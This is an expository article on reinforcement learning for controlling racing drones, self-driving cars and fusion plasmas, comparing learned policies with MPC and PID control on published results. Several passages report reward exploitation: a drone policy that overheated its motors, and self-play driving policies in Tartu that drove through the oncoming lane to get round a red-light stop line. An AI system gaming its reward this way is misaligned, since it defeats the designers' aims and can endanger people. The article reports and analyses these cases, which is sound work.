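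The reward combined progress, a bonus for each gate and penalties for crashing, crossing a gate off centre, losing sight of the next gate and rotating fast. M16, the fastest policy, got no progress reward and relied on the gate bonus. One early policy switched its motors between minimum and maximum power until they overheated. The reward did not account for motor wear, so the team added a penalty for large changes in the motor commands. They also shrank the gate openings in simulation from the real 1.5 m to between 0.4 and 0.55 m. The simulation treated the drone as a single point, so the smaller openings left about half a metre on each side for the drone's width and for errors in its position.

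### Speed and crashes

The team trained several policies, from cautious to aggressive, and named each after its best time in seconds over two laps. For this table, the team varied the simulated drones' properties by up to 30 per cent.

| Policy | Real flights completed | Simulated flights completed | Average time, real | Average time, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M16 | 1 of 4 | 94% | 16.6 s | 17.6 s |
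| M17 | 5 of 7 | 86% | 17.3 s | 18.0 s |
| M18 | 8 of 12 | 86% | 18.8 s | 20.1 s |
| M19 | 5 of 7 | 100% | 19.6 s | 20.2 s |
| M22 | 7 of 9 | 98% | 22.0 s | 22.2 s |
| M23 | 38 of 43 | 100% | 23.7 s | 23.8 s |

The simulator predicted times well but was poor at predicting crashes. If M16's real success rate had been 94 per cent, the chance of three or more crashes in four flights would have been less than one in a thousand. Bahnam and colleagues explain that errors in the position estimate caused some of the real crashes, and that the simulator did not model these errors accurately.

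Several of the failures began in the sensors. Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times gravity, making its readings so wrong that the drone lost track of its position. This caused both of M17's crashes. The team programmed the drone to use accelerations predicted by its physical model whenever the sensor's readings differed greatly from them, and M17 completed all three of its later flights. Camera cables also bent under load and picked up interference, which spoiled between 8 and 75 per cent of the images on ten flights. MonoRace once finished the course with half its images damaged, but two flights ended in crashes. In a race between four autonomous drones, it flew into a slower one because it could not detect other aircraft, and it came third.

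In the knockout tournament, M17 won the quarter-final, and M16 won the semi-final in 16.59 seconds. Neither drone has a recorded time in the final, and *MonoRace* doesn't explain how the organisers chose the winner. The other three autonomous drones lost to human pilots in the first round without recording a time. The tournament shows that MonoRace could beat champions on a track its designers had not chosen, but three races are weak evidence of how often it would do so.

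A human pilot won the next contest, in Abu Dhabi in January 2026. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a press release from the organisers, reports that MinChan Kim and a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute each won four races. In the deciding ninth race, the drone hit a gate while Kim was leading. The institute's team had set the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.03 seconds against 12.83 for the Delft team, but the organisers do not say whether it used reinforcement learning. Delft won the race between several drones this time. Anduril, an American defence company, has planned another contest with identical drones and a final in Ohio in November 2026, according to Blasting News' *Anduril lancia l'AI Grand Prix* (2026).

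### Why learning beat planning

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, investigated why a learned policy would beat optimal control even though engineers understand the physics of a drone well. They compared a policy trained to make progress towards the next gate with two methods based on MPC. Trajectory tracking calculates the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then steers the drone to its planned position at each moment. Contouring control follows a path without fixed times, balancing progress along the path against distance from it.

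All three methods used the same simple model of the drone, though the learned policy could also train on randomised versions of it. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful flights.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | no lap, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
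| Real drone | no lap, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The planners were faster than the learned policy when their model was nearly right, but slower and much less reliable when it was wrong. Engineers can make the planners safer by reducing their speed. In earlier real flights with a lower thrust limit, trajectory tracking completed every flight but took 6.12 seconds a lap.

Song and colleagues ran two further experiments to investigate why reinforcement learning won. In the first, they trained a policy to follow the precomputed trajectory, using the same objective as MPC. It followed the trajectory less accurately than MPC did, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser. In the second, they used the same learning algorithm to train two policies without domain randomisation, one to follow the trajectory and the other to make progress towards the gates. Both flew well in the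 simple simulator, but only the policy trained on progress passed all the gates in the realistic simulator. Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning won because it could optimise a better objective.

A drone that follows a timetable can crash if it falls behind. Suppose the plan is to accelerate from rest at 40 metres per second squared for half a second, covering 5 m, and then turn. If a weak battery reduces the acceleration by 10 per cent, the drone covers only 4.5 m. It cannot catch up because the plan already used full power, so a controller that keeps to the timetable starts the turn half a metre too early, which may be enough to hit a gate. A policy trained on progress has no timetable and can start the turn when the drone reaches the right place.

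Song and colleagues acknowledge that progress towards the next gate is still a proxy for the real aim, the shortest lap time. The proxy's advantage is that it leaves the route and timing open. MPC cannot easily use it, because MPC needs a smooth objective that a computer can optimise within milliseconds.

Song and colleagues also raced their policy against the three champions who had flown against Swift, and it beat them all. But in those races, motion capture gave the drone an almost perfect estimate of its position, which the pilots did not have.

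### Replies from control researchers

In *MPCC++* (2024), Krinner, Romero and colleagues improved contouring control until its lap times were similar to those of the best learned policy. Their controller completed all its flights, in simulation and in reality, at speeds above 80 km/h. The team came from ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich and included two of the researchers who had argued for reinforcement learning in 2023. *Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper on controlling cars at the limit of their grip, concludes from Swift and similar results that reinforcement learning outperforms the best MPC in racing and drifting, which is too strong a claim, at least for drones.

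The researchers required the controller to keep the drone inside a virtual tunnel that narrows at each gate, rather than only penalising distance from the path. They also used real flights to correct the model's errors, much as Swift's designers had corrected their simulator. Finally, they replaced manual tuning with an automatic search for the controller settings that gave the shortest lap time.

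The result weakens the claim that dividing the problem into planning and control makes a drone slow or fragile, since MPCC++ still follows a path. It partly supports the claim about objectives, because the automatic search optimised lap time itself. Krinner and colleagues also provide a mathematical safety guarantee that the learned policies lack. Each plan has to end on a loop that the drone could keep flying safely, so the controller can always find another permitted plan. The guarantee applies to the modelled drone and tolerates some disturbances, but it would not protect a drone whose camera failed.

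*Model Predictive Contouring Control for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Flight* (2021) had already reported faster laps than a world-class pilot, using a method that did not involve learning. Kaufmann and colleagues, however, stated that no traditional method had matched Swift or the champions, even with motion capture. The two claims seem to conflict, although the tracks and pilots may have differed.

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) argue that many comparisons unintentionally favour learning. Researchers usually train a policy on the exact task and objective of the test, but compare it with a conventional controller hand-tuned for hovering. Some also give the policy, but not the controller, information about the path ahead. Kunapuli and colleagues removed these differences for drones that follow a moving target, and used an automatic search to tune the conventional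 controller on the policy's reward. Most of the performance gap disappeared. The conventional controller was more accurate once it had settled on the path, but the learned policy recovered faster from a disturbance and so did better on the more agile tasks.

Their experiments did not involve racing or MPC, but the 2023 comparison had a similar imbalance. An expert had tuned contouring control by hand at the track, while the learned policy came from an automatic search over a huge number of simulated flights. MPCC++ removed much of that imbalance, and its lap times came close to the learned policy's.

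## Driving cars in traffic

Swift could race without knowing where its opponent was, but a car has to share the road with drivers who react to it. If the car edges forward at a junction, another driver may brake or speed up to get through first. The agent cannot observe what other drivers intend, so part of the state is always hidden.

Crashes are also too rare for an agent to learn from on real roads. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites a rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for drivers in the United States, and as high as one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. An agent that drove as well as the average American would need to drive 829,000 km, on average, to experience one such crash.

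### How far a car must drive without a failure

Testing is slow too, because crashes are rare. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of f per mile, the probability of no failures in N miles is e^(−fN), which falls to 5 per cent when fN is about 3. So after N miles without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N.

A fleet would have to drive about 2.5 million km without a police-reported crash to show that it has fewer than one per 829,000 km. A thousand cars that each cover 100 km a day could do this in 25 days. A single crash would raise the bound to about 4.7/N and the required distance to 3.9 million km. The same fleet would have to drive for 13 years to cover the 300 million miles without an accident needed for a kind that happens once in 100 million miles. The calculation assumes that the cars and roads stay the same, so the count has to restart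 after a major change to the policy. A simulator can cover the distance within hours, but the bound then applies only to failures in the simulator.

### Imitating human drivers

The simplest way to learn from recorded driving is behaviour cloning, a form of supervised learning in which a network predicts what the human driver did in each situation. It needs no reward and no crashes. Its weakness is that when the network drives, its actions determine which situations come next. A car travelling at 15 metres per second with its heading half a degree off drifts 13 cm sideways every second, or 1.3 m in ten seconds. Human drivers correct this much sooner, so the recordings contain few examples of cars that far out of position, and the network has little data from which to predict the right action.

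Suppose the policy makes ten decisions a second, gets one in a thousand wrong and never recovers from its first mistake. On average, it spends about 5 of the 100 steps in a ten-second drive off course, and about 150 of the 600 steps in a one-minute drive. The longer drive lasts six times as long but has 30 times as many steps off course. A policy that made mistakes at the same rate but corrected each one at the next step would average 0.1 and 0.6 steps off course. A test that compared single predictions with human actions could score both policies at 99.9 per cent.

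*Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, in simulation and found a similar discrepancy. Longer training on recorded driving brought the program's predicted path closer to the human path than related training methods did, but it also added the most at-fault failures when the program drove.

In a method called DAgger, the learner drives and an expert provides the correct action for the situations the learner reaches. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a version of it to train a policy on simulated camera images. Another remedy is to add a reward, so that the policy can learn from the consequences of its own actions.

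### Combining imitation with reward

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested this combination at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. Their policy maximises

expected return + w × average of log π(a | s)

where the average runs over recorded human actions and w sets the weight of imitation. The second term guides the policy in familiar situations, and the reward matters most where there are few records. The reward covers only safety. It falls from 0 when another vehicle is 1 m away to −1 at contact, and from 0 at 1 m inside the road edge to −2 at 1 m beyond it. The policy has to learn everything else, including traffic rules, from the human drivers.

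The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, divided into ten-second scenes. To find difficult scenes, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash in simulation. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of scenes. A failure means that the car collided or left the road. MGAIL is an imitation method that trains the policy in simulation.

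| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined method had 38 per cent fewer failures than MGAIL. Across all scenes it had slightly more failures, but the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. Some of the gain in the hardest scenes may come from driving shorter distances, which leaves fewer chances to collide. In a separate experiment, a small reward for progress made the policy drive further with little loss of safety.

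The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined policy and found that in 15 of them a replayed vehicle hit the agent after the agent left the recorded path. The same happened in 6 of 40 failures for MGAIL. Real drivers might have braked in some of these cases. A failure in 2.8 per cent of ten-second scenes amounts to one every six minutes, so the results can be used to compare methods but not to predict a crash rate on the road.

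### GIGAFLOW and learning by self-play

In self-play, an agent trains among copies of itself, so the other cars react to it and improve as it does. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple used this method in the GIGAFLOW simulator, without any human driving data. One network controlled up to 150 road users in each of 38,400 simulated worlds. Training with PPO covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It cost less than $5 per million km, or at most about $8,000 in total.

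Most of this driving was uneventful, so the program discarded the steps whose estimated advantage was close to zero, about 80 per cent of the total. This concentrated learning on actions that had turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

The main terms of the reward were as follows, with v as the speed in metres per second.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | 1 |
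| Collision | −(c + 0.1v), with c between 0 and 3 |
| Leaving the road | between 0 and −3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | between 0 and −1 |
| Exceeding a comfort limit, per step | between 0 and −0.1 |

Smaller reward terms encouraged the cars to keep moving and stay in lane, and discouraged reversing. The simulator drew most of the weights at random for each driver, which produced a range of driving styles. At 10 metres per second, the penalty for a collision equals the reward for four waypoints if a driver has c = 3, but for only one if c = 0. The network received the weights of the driver it was controlling but not the other drivers' weights, so it had to cope with others that might be reckless. Up to 5 per cent of drivers sometimes could not see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent braked sharply for no reason. After training, the researchers could make the policy drive cautiously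 by changing its input weights.

The cars could have learned to run red lights because later rewards were discounted. With a discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, a one-minute wait reduces the value of all later rewards by 18 per cent, while a ten-second wait reduces it by 3 per cent. The researchers therefore limited red lights to ten seconds in training, and report that the cars still waited at longer ones in tests.

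*TerraZero* (2026) criticises GIGAFLOW for using only synthetic maps and uniform vehicle dynamics. The training maps were indeed variants of eight synthetic maps with 136 km of road. The criticism of the dynamics is only partly fair, because all vehicles followed the same equations but differed in size, acceleration limits and response to the controls.

### Results on other simulators

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy, without further training, on three benchmarks that other groups had built. CARLA has long routes with staged hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes based on recorded traffic.

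| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW policy | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The earlier systems had been trained or designed for the particular benchmark, so these results are strong evidence that the policy can handle unfamiliar maps and traffic. The researchers devised their own formula for the Waymax score because that benchmark has no overall score. They also describe the recorded scenes as driving "amidst human drivers", which is misleading because the scenes began with real traffic, but a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead then controlled the other cars.

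In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed them and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others happened because the benchmark's own cars swerved into the policy's car or because the scene began with a collision.

### What three million kilometres between incidents means

The researchers also ran long tests in GIGAFLOW itself, and found an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. An incident was any collision or departure from the road. This is 3.6 times the average distance between police-reported crashes in the United States, but the test was much easier than real driving.

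Each simulated world contained 50 copies of the policy, all set to drive cautiously at no more than 72 km/h. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion and made every vehicle seem 10 cm larger on each side as a safety margin. Every road user was at least 2 m long and 1.5 m wide, so the test included no pedestrians. The policy also received the positions of nearby vehicles directly, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that their work largely leaves out perception and that the policy would have to overcome the differences between simulation and reality before it could drive a real car.

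The incident rate depends heavily on the other traffic. The five avoidable collisions in the eight-second Waymax scenes amount to about one every 20 hours of driving, compared with one incident in 17.5 years among copies of the policy. The Waymax scenes may be harder than average driving and contain errors in the recorded data, so they don't give a realistic crash rate either. But more driving among cautious copies would not have revealed those five collisions.

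### Conventions that only the copies share

Copies of one policy can avoid collisions by following a convention that human drivers don't know. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW's approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. No cars collided, but in 59 per cent of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line from both cars changed the outcome only once. A human on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and might not brake. *SPACeR* (2025) likewise warns that policies trained by self-play can diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people.

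The Tartu policy also exploited its reward at traffic lights. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a stop line on red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove round it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA defines a violation differently from the training simulator. The reward had no term for giving way at crosswalks, where the policy stopped for 39 per cent of waiting pedestrians and drove in front of 15 per cent of those already crossing.

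On CARLA, the Tartu policies scored between 17 and 30, compared with 92 to 99 for GIGAFLOW. The lower scores do not refute GIGAFLOW's earlier result, because the Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size and trained on 57 to 630 years of driving instead of 9,500. One Tartu policy collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW's did. Sisask and colleagues could not explain why GIGAFLOW's policy ran so few red lights when its reward seemed similar to theirs.

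A driving policy may not need self-play, in which it trains among copies of itself. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled its own car and up to ten others during training with one that controlled a single car. Self-play gave no consistent advantage in six tests, even with twice as many training updates.

### Reinforcement learning on public roads

PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks, describes its use of reinforcement learning in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Simulated drivers learn by self-play, and their traffic then provides training examples for SuperDrive, the company's driving system. To create difficult situations, the company may command 60 per cent of the simulated drivers to change lanes at once. SuperDrive also learns from more than 7 million miles of expert driving, and a separate safety layer checks its planned paths for collisions before the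 truck follows one. PlusAI claims that the system's safety is "moving beyond human capability", but it presents this as preparation for launch and gives no crash rate to support the claim.

Xiaomi, which makes electric cars, trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning inside a world model, a network that generates realistic traffic scenes. In an example from *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the policy adjusts the car's speed four seconds before a merging vehicle reaches the point where their paths meet. The evaluation used 1,000 simulated scenes, so it does not show how well cars on sale drive.

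Waymo's recent publications deal mainly with data and simulation. *WOD-E2E* (2025) provides selected driving scenes and a score based on human ratings, for systems that turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. Waymo (2026) describes a world model that generates rare situations, such as a vehicle stopped in a motorway lane, to test its driving system before they occur on the road. A job advertisement for Waymo's AI Foundations team lists reinforcement learning among its research areas. This confirms that the company studies the method, but not that its cars use a policy trained with it.

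*ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025, with 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than average human drivers in three categories of severity. The cars combine cameras, lidar and radar with several neural networks, and the company chooses where they operate, so this record measures the whole service and cannot isolate the effect of reward-based training. A fair test of that training would put two versions of the policy in identical cars on the same roads. If the older version crashed once per 829,000 km, detecting a 38 per cent reduction in crashes with 80 per cent probability would take about 45 million miles with each version, which a fleet the size of Waymo's could drive.

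## Shaping the plasma in a fusion reactor

Physicists have equations for the shape of the plasma in a fusion reactor, whereas traffic is hard to simulate because nobody has equations for what other drivers will do. Controlling the plasma is still difficult because the controller has to react to it thousands of times a second.

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which hydrogen nuclei fuse and release energy. Fusion takes place at around 100 million degrees, when the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Magnetic fields keep the plasma away from the walls. One set of coils, together with an electric current in the plasma, creates field lines that spiral around the ring. Another set positions and shapes the plasma. A tall, narrow cross-section holds heat better, but it is unstable, because if the plasma drifts slightly upwards, a force pushes it further up. In the tallest plasma described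 below, a displacement would grow tenfold in 1.6 milliseconds without correction. A sudden loss of the plasma, called a disruption, can damage the machine.

### Separate controllers for current, position and shape

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes the conventional design of a plasma control system. Engineers first calculate the coil currents that should produce the planned plasma. Separate PID controllers then correct the plasma's vertical position, radial position and current, and must not work against one another. Another control loop corrects the shape. No sensor measures the shape directly, so a program reconstructs it from magnetic measurements during the experiment.

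*A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (Wai, Boyer and colleagues, 2026) explains how the shape loop usually works. Engineers calculate how a small change in each coil's current would move each part of the plasma's boundary, and then invert the result. Suppose one more unit of current in coil A moves the top of the plasma up by 2 cm and its outer edge out by 1 cm, while one more unit in coil B moves the top up by 1 cm and the edge out by 2 cm. To raise the top by 3 cm without moving the edge, the controller adds 2 units to A and takes 1 from B. Engineers call such a combination a virtual circuit. Even though a real machine has 10 to 20 coils, they can tune a simple PID controller for each virtual circuit.

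These calculations hold only near the shape the engineers made them for. Changing to a very different shape therefore takes a lot of design work, which Degrave and colleagues hoped to avoid.

### One policy for 19 coils

A team from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced the separate controllers with a single policy on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne with a chamber 1.5 m high and 0.51 m wide. A conventional controller forms the plasma, and the policy takes over at a set time. Every 0.1 milliseconds, the policy receives 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and the targets for that moment, which include 32 points on the plasma's desired boundary. It returns a voltage command for each of the 19 coils.

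The team trained the policy entirely in a physics simulator. The simulator calculates how the voltages change the currents in the coils and the vessel, and finds the plasma shape in which magnetic forces balance the pressure. It describes the pressure and current inside the plasma with simple curves and does not calculate how heat moves through the plasma. For each run, the team drew the plasma's resistance and the parameters of these curves at random from ranges based on past experiments, and did not give the policy these values. They also simulated sensor noise and delays. Training usually took one to three days with 5,000 copies of the simulator.

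The team trained two networks with an actor-critic method. The actor, which is the policy, had to compute its commands within 50 microseconds on the machine, so it had only about 266,000 parameters and no memory. The critic ran only during training, so it could be larger and slower, with about 718,000 parameters and a memory of earlier measurements.

The critic's memory mattered more than its size, since a critic without memory did worse even with 3.4 million parameters. A critic with memory can use earlier measurements to infer more of the plasma's state and so evaluate the actor's actions more accurately, even though the actor receives only the latest measurements.

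### Combining several targets in one reward

The policy has to get the current, position and shape right at the same time, but the reward is a single number. Degrave and colleagues first convert each error into a quality score between 0 and 1, and then combine the scores. With a plain average, the policy could neglect the shape and make up for it with a very accurate current. They therefore used formulas that give more weight to the worst score. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, a follow-up by much of the same team, give one of them, shown here with equal weights:

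R = Σ xᵢ e^(αxᵢ) / Σ e^(αxᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the score for target i. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain average, and as α becomes more negative, the result approaches the lowest score. The table uses α = −5.

| Current score | Shape score | Plain average | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.32 |

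Improving the shape score from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the reward by 0.11, but improving the current score from 0.9 to 1.0 slightly lowers the reward because the better score then gets even less weight. A strongly negative α can also slow learning, because if the policy cannot yet meet one target at all, progress on the others adds almost nothing to the reward.

The designer still has to decide how large an error is acceptable for each target. When the team rewarded one policy only for maintaining the plasma's position and current, the policy made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. A physicist who wanted to study a tall plasma would have had to include its height in the reward.

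### Avoiding what the simulator gets wrong

The designers of Swift, the racing drone, measured and corrected their simulator's errors. The TCV team instead trained the policy to avoid conditions they knew the simulator modelled badly, an approach they call "learned-region avoidance". Some of these conditions lowered the reward, and others ended the simulated run with a large penalty. The team used the same method to enforce operating limits, such as the maximum coil current.

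TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero when a coil's current changes direction and the requested voltage is too low. The team lowered the reward for currents near zero, and the policy learned to apply a higher voltage when it changed a current's direction. This method works only for errors the designers already know about.

### The shapes achieved on TCV

Degrave and colleagues considered errors of up to 5 kiloamperes (kA) in the plasma current and 2 cm in the shape to be reasonable. The table gives the root-mean-square errors on the real machine.

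| Experiment | Current error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of changes in current, height and position | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Plasma nearly twice as tall as wide | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity (a reversed D shape) | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| Snowflake | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

The snowflake shape has two X-points, where the magnetic field in the cross-section is zero. It spreads escaping particles over more of the wall. The policy reduced the distance between these points from 34 cm to 6.6 cm. In another experiment, it held two separate plasmas in the chamber for 200 milliseconds, the full length of the test.

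These results show that a policy trained only in simulation can control a real plasma in several very different shapes. Differences of a few millimetres between the errors mean little, because the program that reconstructs the boundary is accurate only to about 1 cm. Degrave and colleagues did not test a conventional controller on the same targets, so the results do not show which method is more accurate.

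### Accuracy in simulation and on the machine

Tracey and colleagues tried to make the policies more accurate and quicker to train. The original reward gave a full score of 1 for a shape error of 0.5 cm or less, and 0.1 for an error of 5 cm. In simulations of holding a simple shape, the error averaged 0.57 cm, close to the 0.5 cm threshold below which further improvement earned nothing. With a stricter reward, which gave a full score only for zero error and 0.1 for an error of 2.5 cm, the average fell to 0.20 cm.

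Under the stricter reward, a 5 cm error scores less than 0.01, so when a policy starts far from its target, its score barely changes as it improves. When the team applied such a reward to the snowflake's X-points from the start of training, most runs failed to form the shape properly. Training with the lenient reward first and then the strict one reduced the average X-point error in simulation from 0.67 to 0.29 cm.

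The policies also tended to hold the plasma current slightly above or below its target. A PID controller corrects this kind of bias by accumulating past errors, which a network without memory cannot do. Tracey and colleagues therefore added the average past error to the policy's inputs, which greatly reduced the bias in simulation.

Training was slow because the simulator took about 2 seconds to calculate each 0.1-millisecond step, so one second of plasma took more than five hours. The policy also had to learn to handle the beginning of an experiment before it could practise the rest. The team divided a complex experiment into three parts and started some copies of the simulator at each part. This cut training from about 40 hours to 10, and the resulting policy worked on TCV.

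The gains in accuracy did not fully carry over to the machine. The table gives shape errors for the task of holding a simple shape.

| Policy | Simulator | TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training program | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated program and stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation, but on TCV the error increased slightly. Each TCV figure comes from one experiment, or "shot", so this increase may be chance. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training. They conclude that reducing the error further in simulation would bring little benefit for this task until the simulator matches the machine better.

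In the snowflake experiment, the new policy reduced the X-point error on the real machine from 3.7 to 1.7 cm. But the plasma began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover. The error covers only the time before control failed, so it measures the policy's accuracy but not its stability.

### Keeping the risk of an instability below a threshold

The TCV policies control the plasma's boundary, but instabilities can also start inside the plasma. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect in a pattern that lets energy escape, and a disruption often follows. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this instability on DIII-D in San Diego, the largest tokamak in the United States. They warn that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage ITER, the much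 larger international reactor under construction in France.

Physics simulations of tearing are too slow for real-time control, so the team trained a neural network on past DIII-D shots. From the state of the plasma and the planned actions, it predicts the pressure β (beta) 25 milliseconds later and a risk score T between 0 and 1. This network served as the training environment, with the reward

R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

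where k is the highest acceptable risk. At k = 0.5 and a pressure of 2.3, a predicted risk of 0.49 earns 2.3, while a risk of 0.51 earns −0.01. The policy therefore learns to raise the pressure until the predicted risk approaches k.

The policy sets the total power of the heating beams and one feature of the plasma's shape. Conventional controllers then calculate the coil currents and the power of each beam. Seo and colleagues describe six shots in detail.

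| Shot | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 193273 | Conventional, pressure target 2.3 | Instability at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193266 | Conventional, pressure target 1.7 | Stable |
| 193277 | Learned, k = 0.2 | Instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| 193280 | Learned, k = 0.5 | Stable until the planned end |
| 193281 | Learned, k = 0.7 | Stable until the planned end |
| 193282 | Learned, with additional radio heating | Disruption after an unrelated fault in current control |

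Shot 193280 is encouraging because it avoided the instability that ended shot 193273 and performed better over the whole experiment than the cautious conventional shot. But even if the four learned shots had repeated the same test, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate from 7 to 93 per cent.

The team also report that all but one of the earlier shots in the session disrupted, while only two did after learned control began. This comparison favours the policy because the earlier group includes shots in which the instability started before the policy could take over. The claim that the policy kept the risk below 0.5 in shot 193280 is also weaker than it sounds, because the risk estimate comes from the same network used to train the policy.

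At the most cautious setting, k = 0.2, the policy failed because it had already reduced the beam power to its lower limit by the time the network predicted an instability, about 300 milliseconds before the disruption. The operators had set that limit for other reasons and had not included it in training. Seo and colleagues call their work a proof of concept that needs more experiments.

### Results and plans in 2025 and 2026

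Several groups have since tested reinforcement learning on other tokamaks. *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak* (2024) reports that a learned policy on a Chinese machine controlled four shape parameters that the machine's PID system did not. Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg, tested a policy on DIII-D that uses raw magnetic measurements, as the one on TCV did. Its chief executive says in NS Energy's *AI Brings Smarter Control to Fusion* that the experiment covered only the small poloidal coils, one part of the machine's control system. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes a policy that adjusted the plasma's rotation in a DIII-D shot.

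Researchers at Next Step Fusion have also trained a policy to start up a plasma on EAST, another Chinese tokamak, but so far only in simulation. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) tested one policy on 1,024 combinations of targets. It moved the plasma off the wall into the desired type of shape in 86 per cent of the tests, but kept it there until the test ended at 1.2 seconds in only 58 per cent. For the highest plasma currents, the figures were 59 and 28 per cent. The researchers think some of those targets may be physically impossible.

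Princeton researchers have tested PACMAN, a framework that combines several machine learning models, in five experiments on a working fusion machine. According to SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun*, PACMAN usually completes a cycle of measurement and control in about 20 milliseconds, and people set the goals. That is fast enough to adjust heating, but 200 times slower than the policy that controlled TCV's coils.

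DeepMind's partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a tokamak called SPARC, is still mostly a plan. Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reports that the company will use TORAX, Google's open-source plasma simulator, to prepare SPARC, which it then expected to begin full operation in late 2026 or early 2027. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the partners intend to combine TORAX with reinforcement learning to find efficient ways to run the reactor, and later to develop AI systems that control it. *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками* (Antipov, October 2026) reports plans for a digital copy of SPARC that would learn from each shot. None of these announcements reports a learned policy controlling a plasma in SPARC.

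### The case for conventional control

Engineers can often prove that a conventional controller is stable, at least for a model of the machine. In a simplified version of the vertical problem, z is the plasma's displacement, which grows by a factor a in each 0.1-millisecond step if nothing corrects it. The controller pushes the plasma back by k times the displacement, but its latest measurement is one step old:

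zₜ₊₁ = a zₜ − k zₜ₋₁

In this model, the displacement dies away whenever k is greater than a − 1 and less than 1. For TCV's tallest plasma, a is about 1.15, so k has to be between about 0.15 and 1. With k = 0.5, the controller is stable for every a from 1 up to 1.5. At a = 1.5, the instability grows almost three times as fast as it does in TCV's tallest plasma. The proof covers every value of a in that range, whereas a simulator can test only a sample of them.

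Engineers also calculate a phase margin, which measures how much extra delay a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Wai and colleagues calculated that using two more coils for vertical control on NSTX-U, a tokamak at Princeton, would increase this margin by 6 degrees. For an oscillation of 100 cycles per second, the loop could then tolerate about 0.17 milliseconds more delay.

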